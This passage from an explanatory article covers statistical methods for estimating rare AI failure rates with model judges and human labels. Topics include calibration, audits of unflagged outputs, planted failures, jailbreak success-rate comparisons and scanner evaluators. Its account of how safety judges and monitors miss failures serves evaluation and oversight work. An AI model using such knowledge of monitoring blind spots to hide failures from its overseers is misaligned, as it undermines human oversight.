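Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, and each calibration set was a random 10% of the votes, or 41 to 49 human labels. The 90% intervals averaged 76 to 96 percentage points wide with the Rogan–Gladen formula, 35 to 44 with plain PPI and 27 to 30 with PPI++. Raw judge scores gave much narrower intervals, but in several cases these never contained the true win rate.

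Human labels alone would have done about as well as the best of these methods. The ordinary formula gives a 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide for 41 to 49 votes on an evenly matched pair. The judges were too weak to add much, with an estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46.

According to a plain-language summary on the conference page for *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, PPI is "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of human labels. The clearest exception is a calibration set with extra failures, like the one above, because such a set suits the Rogan–Gladen formula but not PPI.

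### Choosing which outputs to label

The factor-two limit assumes that people label a simple random sample. They can do better by labelling more of the outputs the judge is likely to get wrong, if selection within each group is still random and the tester corrects for the different sampling rates.

Suppose the judge in the running example has labelled 100,000 outputs, flagging 2,780 and passing the rest. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 28 flagged outputs. The standard survey formula for stratified sampling gives the most efficient split as 222 flagged outputs and 778 passed ones.

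1. People label 222 of the 2,780 flagged outputs. On average 64 are failures, so about 800 of the flagged outputs are failures.
2. People label 778 of the 97,220 passed outputs. On average 1.6 are failures, so about 200 of the passed outputs are failures.
3. Adding the two gives 1,000 failures in 100,000 outputs, or 1%.

The standard error falls to 0.18 points, compared with 0.28 for PPI++ on a random sample. To get this precision without a judge, people would have to label about 3,100 random outputs. The tester doesn't know the best split in advance, but a poor one widens the interval without biasing the estimate.

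Almost four fifths of the remaining variance comes from the passed outputs. Each failure people find among them represents about 125 outputs and adds 0.125 points to the estimate. In one out of five samples, the 778 passed outputs contain no failures, so the estimate leaves out missed failures.

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines this kind of grouping with PPI and lets the tester choose a different λ for each group, which helps if the judge is more reliable on some kinds of output than on others. Dorner and colleagues tested the combination on capable new models and found that ordinary stratified sampling would rarely need more than twice as many human labels to match its precision.

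Active labelling gives every output its own probability of going to a human. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, start from the judge's label and add a correction whenever the expensive rater is also consulted:

corrected label = judge label + (expensive label − judge label) / (probability of asking for the expensive label)

The correction is zero for outputs without an expensive label. If an output had a 10% chance of selection, its correction is multiplied by ten, because it represents ten similar outputs. The average of the corrected labels is unbiased for any choice of probabilities above zero. The most efficient probabilities are proportional to the judge's root mean squared error on each output, except that outputs above a certain level of uncertainty always go to the expensive rater.

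They also work out the best rate when every output has the same probability of going to the expensive rater. If the judge's mean squared error is larger than the variance of the expensive labels, the best choice is to send every output to the expensive rater and ignore the judge. This is true in the running example, where the mean squared error is 2.18% and the variance is 0.99%.

The measured savings were largest when the researchers could take the settings from earlier, similar comparisons. Active labelling could estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 in Chatbot Arena, with a typical error of 5 points, for about 40% of the budget required when using only the expensive rater. But the expensive rater in this test was a model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap one was a small model trained to imitate it, so the result provides little evidence about savings in human labour.

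When no earlier comparison was available to supply the settings, the researchers spent 200 expensive labels on estimating them, and the gains were smaller. In one of these tests, humans labelled whether a system's answers were correct and supported by the document it cited. Active labelling still beat human labels alone, but was only slightly better than choosing the outputs at random, because the judge's estimates of its own uncertainty hardly distinguished easy outputs from hard ones. Yes-or-no labels also leave less room for improvement. If a judge is right on nearly every output, its expected error varies little from one output to another, unless its few mistakes are concentrated on outputs that the tester can recognise in advance.

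## Rare failures and the failures nobody flagged

The strictest safety claims concern failure rates around 0.1%. If a system fails at that rate, a random sample of 1,000 human-labelled outputs contains one failure on average and none 37% of the time. If the sample contains exactly one failure, the judge's estimated TPR is either 100% or 0%. Even if the judge catches that failure, the exact 95% lower bound on its TPR is only 5%. People would have to read about 50,000 random outputs to collect 50 failures, the number in the earlier calibration set.

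Each correction has a different weakness when failures are rare. With the running example's FPR of 2%, the sampling error in the estimated FPR alone gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate a standard error of 0.57 percentage points, more than five times the failure rate. A judge that raises no false alarms removes this error, but the failure rate is then the flagged rate divided by a TPR that could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. PPI++ doesn't need an estimate of the TPR, but with it 1,000 human labels give only about as much precision as 1,030 would without it.

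Intervals based on the normal approximation are also unreliable when failures are rare. With 1,000 human labels and no judge, the usual 95% interval contains a true rate of 0.1% only about 63% of the time, because it excludes that rate whenever the sample has no failures.

*Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in real data. It compares five ways of estimating the share of fraudulent card payments in a set of 142,404, of which 223 (0.16%) were fraudulent. Labelling 2.5% of the payments at random would find between five and six frauds on average. Over 1,000 repetitions, the 95% intervals from random labelling contained the true share 92.1% of the time, both with PPI and without a model. For the three methods that used a model's scores to choose which payments to label, the figures were only 63.4%, 64.6% and 82.0%. On the seven other datasets, all the methods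 came close to 95%.

### Checking only the flags

When a judge flags few outputs, testers can save a lot of work by having people check only the flagged ones, as the researchers behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* did. These checks measure the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are correct. Multiplying the flagged rate by the precision gives the confirmed failure rate:

flagged rate × precision = TPR × θ

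In the running example, multiplying the measured failure rate by the precision gives a confirmed rate of 2.78% × 28.8% = 0.8%, while the true rate θ is 1%. Precision can't exceed one, so this correction can lower a measured failure rate but never raise it. An upper bound on the confirmed rate is a bound on TPR × θ, and the TPR can't be estimated by reading only flagged outputs.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. A reference test such as a biopsy verifies the result of a screening test, but doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose screening result was abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer:

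| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a TPR of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of the others. The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, scales the biopsy results in each group up to the group's full size, as in the last column. By this estimate, the scan caught about 67 of 117 cancers, a TPR of 57%. The correction assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, those who had a biopsy are no more likely to have cancer than those who did not.

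Even this correction depends on a handful of patients. If the biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected TPR would be 77%. It would be 87% with one cancer and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected TPR of 100% because its reference test had found no missed cases. One missed case would have reduced the figure to 70%.

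In simulated screening studies of 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the reference test, the 95% intervals for the corrected AUROC contained the true value only 77% of the time. In another simulation, 60% of patients had the reference test, but hardly any of them were missed cases, and coverage fell to 67%. The number of missed cases that the reference test finds therefore matters more than the number of patients who take it.

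Verification bias is easy to overlook. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, a review by Greenes and Begg found that 26% of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 had verification bias that their authors had not noticed.

A large prostate cancer trial shows how much a test can miss. Doctors have traditionally recommended a biopsy when a man's blood level of the protein PSA exceeds 4 ng/ml. The trial offered every participant a biopsy after seven years, regardless of PSA level. *Getting It Right* reports that in the placebo group, more than half of the men found to have cancer had had normal PSA tests and physical examinations throughout. *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer* reports that about 15% of men with a normal examination and a PSA below 4 had cancer. Many of these cancers would never have caused harm, but a study that biopsied only men with high PSA would have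 missed them.

### An audit of the unflagged outputs

People have to read some of the outputs the judge passed to bound the number of missed failures. Suppose a judge flags 500 of 1,000,000 outputs. People read all 500 and confirm 300 as failures, for a confirmed failure rate of 0.03%. They also read a random 3,000 of the 999,500 unflagged outputs and find no failures.

By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged outputs, or about 1,000, could still be failures. Adding the 300 confirmed failures gives at most 1,300 in a million, so the audit supports an upper bound of 0.13%, more than four times the confirmed rate. The judge therefore caught 300 of at most 1,300 failures, a TPR of at least 23%.

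| Unflagged outputs read, with no failures | Missed failures still possible | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 9,900 | 1.02% |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 0.13% |
| 4,280 | 700 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 100 | 0.04% |

A single failure among the 3,000 would represent 333 unflagged outputs, more than all the confirmed failures combined, and would raise the bound to 0.19%.

Showing that the judge missed at most 100 failures takes about 30,000 human labels, which would cost about $55,000 at the StrongREJECT panel's rates. Even then, the audit will probably find at least one missed failure unless the judge missed far fewer than 100. If it missed exactly 100, the sample would contain about three of them on average, and none only 5% of the time. The sample has an even chance of containing none if the judge missed about 23.

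Developers who fail an audit may be tempted to draw a new sample and try again. If 0.1% of the unflagged outputs are failures, a single sample of 3,000 has a 5% chance of containing no failures, but the chance that at least one of ten such samples contains none is 40%. The tester has to count the failures from every sample, or fix the number of attempts in advance and use a stricter confidence level for each.

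### The elusion test in legal review

Lawyers call this kind of audit an elusion test. In a lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that are responsive, meaning relevant to the other side's requests. Software usually helps select them from collections that can run to millions. Recall is the share of responsive documents that the review finds, and it corresponds to a judge's TPR. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) defines elusion as the share of unselected documents that are responsive. To estimate it, lawyers read a random sample of the unselected documents, typically 1,000 to 2,400, according to a court decision summarised by the law firm Sidley.

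Samples of this size provide little information about rare documents. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) gives the example of a sample of 1,600 with no responsive documents, which is still consistent with an elusion of up to 0.23%. (This is the top of a two-sided interval. The rule of three gives 0.19%.) Lawyers often describe a sample of about 2,400 as having a margin of error of 2%, but that means two percentage points of the whole collection, which is twenty times a failure rate of 0.1%.

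Low elusion is also weak evidence of a good review. Grossman and Cormack imagine a review that finds nothing in a collection where 1% of documents are responsive, yet its elusion is only 1%.

Repeated testing causes problems here too. Lewis and colleagues examine a common practice in which reviewers re-estimate recall after each batch of documents and stop the first time the estimate reaches the target. This tends to end the review too early, because an estimate can reach the target by luck. In their simplest example, with a target of 50% and ten sampled documents, true recall averages about 45% when the review stops.

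Elusion tests can also miss mistakes made by human reviewers. In many reviews, the software passes promising documents to people, who make the final decision. An elusion test samples only the documents the software left behind, so it can't reveal a responsive document that a reviewer wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by an executive at a legal technology company, describes a study from June 2026 in which the elusion sample contained no responsive documents, giving an estimated recall of 100%. An expert who read a random sample of the whole collection, without seeing the earlier labels, put recall at 64%. In a 2024 study, sampling every group of documents lowered one estimate from 94% to 65%. In April 2025, a US court refused to accept an elusion sample as the only check.

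The corresponding gap in the AI audit is the 200 flagged outputs that people judged not to be failures. Even if all 200 were failures, the bound would rise only from 0.13% to 0.15%. Mistakes by the people who read the 3,000 unflagged outputs affect the bound far more, because each output they read represents 333 unflagged outputs.

### The reviewers' own errors

Grossman and Cormack cite two studies of legal document review in which human reviewers found on average 59% and 50% of the responsive documents. If reviewers in the AI audit caught only 59% of failures, finding none in 3,000 outputs would still allow about 1,700 missed failures, and the bound would rise from 0.13% to 0.2%. Safety reviewers may do better or worse, depending on the criterion and the time they have.

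Many of the lawyers' mistakes were clear-cut. In *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, Grossman and Cormack (2011) studied a public test of review methods in which law students and contract lawyers labelled nearly 50,000 documents. Participating teams appealed about 5% of the labels to a senior lawyer, who overturned 89% of those. Of the overturned labels, 1,100 had marked documents as non-responsive. In one case, a reviewer had judged an email irrelevant to a request about destroying documents, even though its sender planned to be "shredding" until 11am.

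When Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of the overturned labels, they judged that nearly 90% had been clear mistakes by the first reviewer and only about 5% were arguable. They had expected most of these disagreements to be about borderline documents. The senior lawyers were fallible too. Grossman, who was one of them, reread ten of her most contestable decisions without seeing her earlier answers and fully repeated only five. The study could find mistakes only in labels that some team had appealed.

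The other documents reviewers see also influence their judgments. Roegiest and Cormack (2016), in *Impact of Review-Set Selection on Human Assessment for Text Classification*, found experimentally that people judged the same documents relevant 54% of the time when the surrounding documents came from random or uncertainty-based selection, but 42% of the time when software had chosen them for their relevance. Reviewers who know that a judge has already passed every output they see may also expect to find no failures. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, warn that if reviewers know or can guess the earlier labels, nobody can put a limit on the resulting error.

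Their remedy is to shuffle the samples together and hide where each document came from. For a typical case, they suggest 400 documents that the review selected, 400 that human reviewers rejected and 1,600 that the software left behind. An AI audit could mix flagged and unflagged outputs in the same way.

### Sampling by judge score

If the judge scores how likely each output is to be a failure, testers can look for missed failures by sampling high-scoring unflagged outputs more often and weighting each result by the inverse of its selection probability, as in active labelling.

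Suppose the judge in the audit missed 100 failures. Of these, 80 are among the 9,500 unflagged outputs with scores just below the threshold, and 20 are among the other 990,000 unflagged outputs. A simple random sample of 3,000 unflagged outputs contains no failures 74% of the time. If people instead read 1,500 outputs from each group, they find about 13 failures in the higher-scoring group, where each sampled output represents about six. The standard error of the estimated number of missed failures falls from about 180 to 120. People also get examples of what the judge tends to miss.

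Score-based sampling, however, gives a worse upper bound. Even if the 1,500 labelled low-scoring outputs include no failures, the upper bound on that group's failure rate is 0.2%, or almost 2,000 missed failures. For a simple random sample with no failures, the bound was only 1,000. To get a tighter bound from score-based sampling, the tester would have to assume that low-scoring outputs are almost never failures, which is part of what the audit was supposed to check.

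A normal-approximation interval can hide this weakness. In 97% of samples, people find none of the 20 low-scoring failures. The estimate is then about 80 on average, with an apparent standard error of only about 20, because the sample provides no evidence of failures in the large group.

Wu and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the fraud data, though they didn't test this explanation. Their model gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%. The three score-based methods made half of their selections at random, so such a fraud could have as little as half its usual chance of selection, or about 1.25%. Finding one could add almost 0.06 percentage points to the estimated fraud rate and widen the interval. Samples without any would tend to give estimates that were too low and intervals that were too narrow.

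### Planting known failures

Seeding avoids the search for rare failures. Testers mix known failures in with ordinary outputs and count how many of them the judge flags. Suppose they plant 200 and the judge catches 160. The estimated TPR is 80%, with a 95% lower bound of about 75%. If the judge also caught at least 75% of the real failures, the 300 confirmed failures mean there are at most about 400 in the million outputs, or 0.04%. This matches the bound from 30,000 clean human labels and requires preparing only 200 outputs.

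That bound holds only if the judge catches real failures at least as often as planted ones. Suppose most of the planted failures are blatant and most of the real ones are subtle, so the judge's TPR is 80% on the planted failures but 35% on the real ones. The 300 confirmed failures then imply about 860 in total, which makes the true rate 0.086%, more than twice the supposed bound. Planting more failures of the same kinds would only make the tester more confident in the wrong TPR.

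The source of the planted failures therefore matters. Past incidents are realistic, but most are known because a judge or a user noticed them, so they underrepresent failures that are hard to notice. Testers can write subtle failures or have a model generate them, but only of kinds they have thought of. A random audit of unflagged outputs has neither limitation, so even a small one is worth doing alongside seeding. In the example, the 3,000 clean labels put an upper bound of 1,300 on the total number of failures, even if the planted failures were nothing like the real ones.

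Testers can use planted failures to check human reviewers as well. If they hide some among the 3,000 unflagged outputs and the reviewers catch 80% of them, the audit's upper limit on missed failures rises from 1,000 to about 1,250. Again, this assumes that planted failures are as hard to spot as real ones.

Testers can also search the unflagged outputs deliberately. Grossman and Cormack recommend extra keyword searches among the documents that a review left behind, especially when responsive documents are rare and lawyers can guess what the difficult ones look like. AI testers could similarly search for a chemical's street names or for code that disables logging. Any failure they find is one the judge missed, and they can plant similar ones in the next test. But the search doesn't select outputs with known probabilities, so testers can't scale its results up to a failure rate, and finding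 nothing doesn't lower the bound.

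## Reusing a judge's error rates across models and test conditions

All the corrections so far need human labels, and a developer who tests a new model every few weeks would have to pay for them each time. The developer could instead measure a judge's TPR and FPR once and apply them to every later model. For this to work, Lee and colleagues require the judge's verdict to depend only on whether the output is a failure, so that its TPR and FPR are the same on the new outputs as on the calibration set, though the failure rate can change.

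They simulated such a change by keeping the test set accuracy at 50% and varying the calibration set accuracy from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased throughout. PPI, which needs calibration outputs from the same population as the test set, was biased whenever the two accuracies differed.

PPI++ can't use another model's labels either, unless it reduces to the Rogan–Gladen formula, as Fiedler proves. With those labels, PPI++ estimates the new model's failure rate by taking the old model's rate and adding λ times the difference between the two models' flagged rates. If the judge's error rates are the same for both models, that difference is J times the difference in their failure rates. The estimate is therefore correct only when λ = 1/J, which makes the two formulas identical.

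The condition often fails. A judge may catch blatant failures but miss subtle ones, react to style, or favour outputs that resemble its own, and these effects can vary from model to model. Lee and colleagues mention length and style as possible influences on the error rates, and discuss a weaker condition that allows the rates to depend on such features.

### What a mismatch does to the estimate

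Suppose a tester measures the judge on an old model and applies the result to a new one. In terms of failures, Fiedler's formula for the resulting bias is

bias = [θ × (new TPR − old TPR) + (1 − θ) × (new FPR − old FPR)] / old J

Dividing by J magnifies any difference between the judge's error rates on the two models, just as it magnifies sampling error. In the running example, suppose the judge's FPR is 2% on the old model but 1.5% on the new one, perhaps because the new model writes more plainly. Correcting with the old FPR then gives a failure rate of 0.37% instead of 1%. If the FPR on the new model is 2.5%, the corrected rate is 1.63%. More labels from the old model would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

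When a tester compares two models with the same calibration set, the FPR cancels out:

estimated difference = difference in flagged rates / J

Shared calibration therefore can't change which model looks better, as long as J is positive. If the judge's raw scores put two models in the wrong order, the correction keeps that order and widens the gap.

### Two exam subjects and two judges

Fiedler tested shared calibration on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Two larger models, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read their reasoning without the final answer and judged whether it led to the correct option. The reference labels came from the answer key.

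A third of the questions formed the calibration set. For shared calibration, Fiedler measured the judges' error rates on Qwen's answers only and applied them to both models, as a developer might when comparing a new model with one already in use. PPI++ used the same total number of labels, divided between the two models.

The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

| Subject and judge | True difference | Raw scores | Shared calibration (95% interval) | PPI++ (95% interval) |
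|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

Gemma was the better model in biology, but shared calibration put it far behind Qwen, with intervals for the difference that excluded zero. The raw score differences already had the wrong sign, and dividing them by the judges' J on Qwen's answers (0.38 and 0.53) made Gemma's apparent deficit 2.6 and 1.9 times as large.

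Both judges rejected 25% of Gemma's correct biology answers but only 1% to 3% of Qwen's (this is the FPR if a wrong answer counts as a failure). Because the two judges had the same FPR on Gemma, the cause may be something about how Gemma wrote its answers. With Mistral Large as the judge, applying the error rates measured on Qwen to Gemma gave an estimated failure rate of 76%, when the true rate was 23%.

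Calibrating the Rogan–Gladen formula separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the biology intervals were then 99 and 116 points wide. PPI++ got the sign of the difference between the models right but overestimated its size. The published error rates are consistent with Gemma having answered 193 of the 239 calibration questions correctly and Qwen 163, a gap of 12.6 points. PPI++ starts from that gap, and such weak judges can do little to correct it, so the overestimate looks like the result of an unlucky calibration split.

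A raw comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large, acting as the judge, overstated both models' accuracy by about 39 points. Because the errors nearly cancelled, the estimated difference between the models was 2.5 points, close to the true 2.6. Shared calibration increased the estimated difference to 12.6 points.

These are accuracy tests on models that get many answers wrong, so the sizes of the errors may not carry over to safety tests. The relative importance of the FPR and TPR does change with the failure rate. A one-point mismatch in the FPR has 99 times the effect of a one-point mismatch in the TPR at a failure rate of 1%, but only three times the effect at 25%.

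### Two diagnostics and a blind spot

Fiedler recommends that testers report J for each model and the difference in J between the models, both with confidence intervals, before trusting a corrected comparison. A low J makes corrections unstable. If the interval for the difference excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a calibration set.

The checks clearly detected a problem in biology, where both judges had a much lower J on Gemma's answers (0.09 and 0.18) than on Qwen's, and the intervals for the difference excluded zero. In mathematics the intervals included zero, but shared calibration still produced a significant gap between two nearly equal models. Fiedler therefore treats passing the checks as necessary but not sufficient for sharing calibration across models.

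The difference in J also doesn't reflect equal changes in the TPR and FPR. If both rise by the same amount, J stays the same, but both increases raise the flagged rate. Suppose the running example's judge has a TPR of 82% and an FPR of 4% on a new model, instead of 80% and 2%. J is still 0.78, but the old error rates would give an estimated failure rate of 3.6% instead of the true 1%.

Fiedler's engineering questions are a partial example. Mistral Large caught 64% of Gemma's wrong answers and 80% of Qwen's, and it wrongly rejected 30% of Gemma's correct answers (the FPR) and 35% of Qwen's. These differences partly cancelled in J, and the interval for the difference in J between the models included zero. Using one calibration for both models put Gemma 20.8 points ahead, but its true lead was 1.2 points. For rare failures, testers should therefore compare the FPRs directly.

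Both checks need human labels for every model, so testers still have to do much of the labelling that reusing error rates was meant to avoid. Fiedler suggests that once testers have established that a judge is stable across a set of models, they can share calibration in later evaluations. That is reasonable for the same models, but a new model might write in a way that changes the judge's error rates.

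### How a weaker judge can reverse a ranking

A judge's error rates can also depend on how good the evaluated model is. Dorner and colleagues give an extreme example in their Proposition 1, where a judge answers yes-or-no questions itself and marks other models by whether they agree with it. The other models are all strictly better than the judge, meaning they are right whenever it is right. The judge then ranks them in exactly the wrong order.

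| Question | Judge | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | right | right | right | right |
| 8 | wrong | right | right | right |
| 9 | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| True accuracy | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | | 90% | 80% | 70% |

Model C loses three marks for being right where the judge is wrong. Model A loses only one, because it shares two of the judge's mistakes. In general, a model agrees with the judge when both are right, which happens as often as the judge is right, or when both are wrong, which happens as often as the model is wrong. Therefore

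accuracy according to the judge = judge's accuracy + 1 − true accuracy

and each improvement in a model lowers its score by the same amount.

Using error rates measured on an older model would make this worse. Suppose the older model gets only questions 1 to 5 right. The judge flags two of the model's five wrong answers and none of its right ones, so the judge's TPR is 40% and its FPR is zero. With these rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives estimated failure rates of 25%, 50% and 75% for models A, B and C, while the true rates are 20%, 10% and zero.

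Real models don't fit the pattern perfectly, and questions with more than two options weaken it, because two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Dorner and colleagues marked ten leading models of 2024 using the answers of Llama 3 70B, which was right on 79% of the questions. The resulting ranking was badly scrambled but not reversed. A simulated judge that was right only 60% of the time, but made its mistakes at random, kept the order almost intact. For ranking, a judge that shares the evaluated models' mistakes can therefore be worse than one that makes more mistakes at random.

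### Changing the evaluator in a safety scanner

Safety teams often use vulnerability scanners, which send a model many known attacks and report the share that succeed. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, examined how much the results depend on the evaluator, the component that decides whether an attack succeeded. They ran 25 categories of attack from Garak, a widely used open-source scanner, against Mistral-Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini. They labelled each output with both Garak's default evaluators, which mostly match keywords and patterns, and Grok 4.1 as a judge.

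The two sets of labels differed on more than 5% of outputs in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of outputs in six. In the "Misleading" category, they differed on 97%. Like any agreement rate, these figures limit how much the overall success rate could differ between the two sets of labels, but they don't measure how much it did. The headline uncertainty of ±33% in success rates has the same limitation, since it appears to be one minus the agreement between Grok and another model, GPT-5.2. Success rates can change a lot depending on the judge, as they did when Nguyen and colleagues scored translation attacks with both phrase-matching and a model judge.

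Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2's labels as the reference to compare the evaluators' accuracy. One of the researchers labelled 200 outputs by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93%. In the 22 unstable categories, Grok matched GPT-5.2's labels on 89% of outputs and the default evaluators matched them on 72%, though the defaults did better in four categories. Using Grok throughout added about $5 to the cost of a scan.

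Accuracy also varied between attacks. The default evaluators were right on 2% of outputs in the "Misleading" category, 21% in a category of requests for malware, and 99% in one called "Snowball". A TPR and FPR averaged over all the attacks in a calibration set may therefore be wrong for a different mix of attacks, even if the model and the judge stay the same.

### When attack success rates are comparable

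A fair comparison requires more than a judge with known error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two attack success rates are comparable if the underlying quantities are comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and the reported rates are valid measurements of those quantities. They illustrate conceptual coherence with a medical trial that compares two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on an old one. A higher survival rate for the new treatment would not show that it is better, however large the trial.

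Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to make the quantities they are estimating explicit by specifying what counts as success, which distribution of harmful requests the test represents, and the attack conditions, such as what the attacker knows. Testers also have to say how they combine repeated attempts at a request into one result.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a large study of jailbreaks that gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per request but gave the unaltered requests only one. They repeated the baseline on Llama 2 7B with 50 attempts and a setting that makes the model's responses more varied. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of requests, compared with 88% reported for the best jailbreak. The small gap is hard to interpret because the judges weren't identical, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage could have come from the extra attempts.

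A second case shows how a comparison can fail the validity condition. Two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and 90% and 30% on the second. It is right on 80% of each system's outputs, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. J is 0.6 for both systems, so comparing J would not reveal the problem. A tester who used the judge's error rates on the first system to correct the second system's measured rate would estimate its true rate at 73%.

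Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and, where relevant, each attack method. Attacks that add strings of gibberish to a request, for example, may produce odd responses that a judge mistakes for successes. They also warn that testers often can't repair a bad comparison without detailed logs.

### When a calibration set goes out of date

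Even for a single product, a calibration set can go out of date when the developer changes the model, the judge or the failure criterion. The cost of renewing it depends on which one changed. The table assumes 1,000 calibration outputs, with human labels at about $1.84 each, the StrongREJECT panel's price, and judge labels at the price of Claude Opus 5.5 in Subramanian's tests.

| Change | What the tester has to do | Approximate cost |
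|---|---|---|
| New judge or judge prompt | Run the judge on the old outputs and compare with the old human labels | $8 |
| New model | Get human and judge labels for the new model's outputs | $1,850 |
| New failure criterion | Reread the outputs whose labels could change, then rerun the judge with the new criterion | up to $1,850 |

If a new criterion is strictly more lenient than the old one, people need to reread only the outputs they previously marked as failures. In a calibration set with 50 failures and 950 passes, that would cost about $90. If the new criterion is strictly tougher, they have to reread the 950 passes instead.

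The effects of replacing a judge are hard to predict, but checking for them takes little work. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had successive versions of three open-weight models score the same research proposals. The new Qwen was more lenient than the old one. The new Gemma was harsher on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote specific comments about each. A tester who read only the comments might not have noticed the problem with the scores.

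Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge with about 200 calls on a small set of examples from the same field. The tester checks whether the scores still separate good examples from bad ones, then whether the order has changed, and finally whether the scores have merely shifted. A check this small can understate how much the judge has changed. When they replaced GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5, the two versions' scores fell on opposite sides of the cutoff for 12.5% of 48 test proposals but 33% of a larger set. Even if a safety judge's verdicts stayed the same on all 48 examples, the upper bound on the share of verdicts that changed would be 6%, three times the FPR in the running example.

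A judge can also change without notice, because many developers use judge models that another company hosts and updates. A rise in the flagged rate could then mean a worse product or a stricter judge. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by having the current judge repeatedly rescore a set of human-labelled outputs. The outputs and their labels stay the same, so a lasting shift in the gap between judge and human scores must come from the judge.

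Repeating an ordinary significance test for a shift after every new score causes many false alarms. In simulations where nothing had changed, this approach reported a change in 75% of runs. Li instead places a running series of bets against the hypothesis of no change. If nothing has changed, the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever growing tenfold, however often the tester checks.

Li tested this on a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which changed average scores by at most 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 labelled outputs and one rescoring for every five new items, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. On the first dataset, detection typically took about 500 items and 100 rescorings, and cost about 16 cents in total. With 50 labelled outputs and one rescoring for every 20 items, the method detected the switch in only 4 of 60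 runs on each dataset.

Testers can't learn how the judge handles a new model's outputs by rescoring old ones, so they need fresh human labels. They need fewer if they focus on measuring the FPR, which matters most when failures are rare. Suppose the judge flags 2.78% of a large sample from the new model, and people read 200 of the flagged outputs, at a cost of about $370, and confirm 58 as failures. False alarms then make up about 1.97% of all outputs, give or take 0.17 points. People would have to read about 25,000 randomly chosen outputs to measure the FPR this precisely.

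The tester then reuses only the old TPR, dividing the confirmed failure rate of about 0.8% by 80% to get 1%. If the judge catches only 60% of the new model's failures, this estimate will be a quarter too low, and the tester could find the error only by auditing the unflagged outputs.

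## What can be stated when no labels are fully trusted

The corrections described so far can only recover the failure rate that the reference labellers would find. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time, a judge labels every output correctly, and the human raters who supply the reference labels catch 70% of failures without raising false alarms. The judge flags 1% of outputs and the raters flag 0.7%, so when compared with the raters' labels, the judge seems to raise false alarms on 0.3% of outputs. Given enough labels, PPI and the Rogan–Gladen formula would both lower the judge's accurate estimate of 1% to the raters' 0.7%.

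### From the reference rate to the true rate

The raters either flag a failure or miss it, so the failure rate is the sum of two shares of all outputs, the failures they flag and the failures they miss. The first share can't be larger than the reference rate, which is the share of all outputs that the raters flag, rightly or wrongly. Therefore

failure rate ≤ reference rate + share of outputs that are missed failures

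If the raters flag 0.1% of outputs, and up to 1% of all outputs may be failures they missed, we can conclude only that the failure rate is at most 1.1%. More labels from the same raters would make the 0.1% more precise but would not change the 1% bound on missed failures.

Testers may find it easier to judge what share of the failures their raters catch. If raters catch 70% and raise no false alarms, the failure rate is the reference rate divided by 0.7, so an interval of 0.5% to 1.5% becomes 0.7% to 2.1%. If the raters also raise false alarms, the upper end still holds, by the earlier U / TPR bound, but the lower end does not. For example, if they might wrongly flag 0.5% of acceptable outputs, the lower end falls to zero, because at a reference rate of 0.5% every flag could be a mistake.

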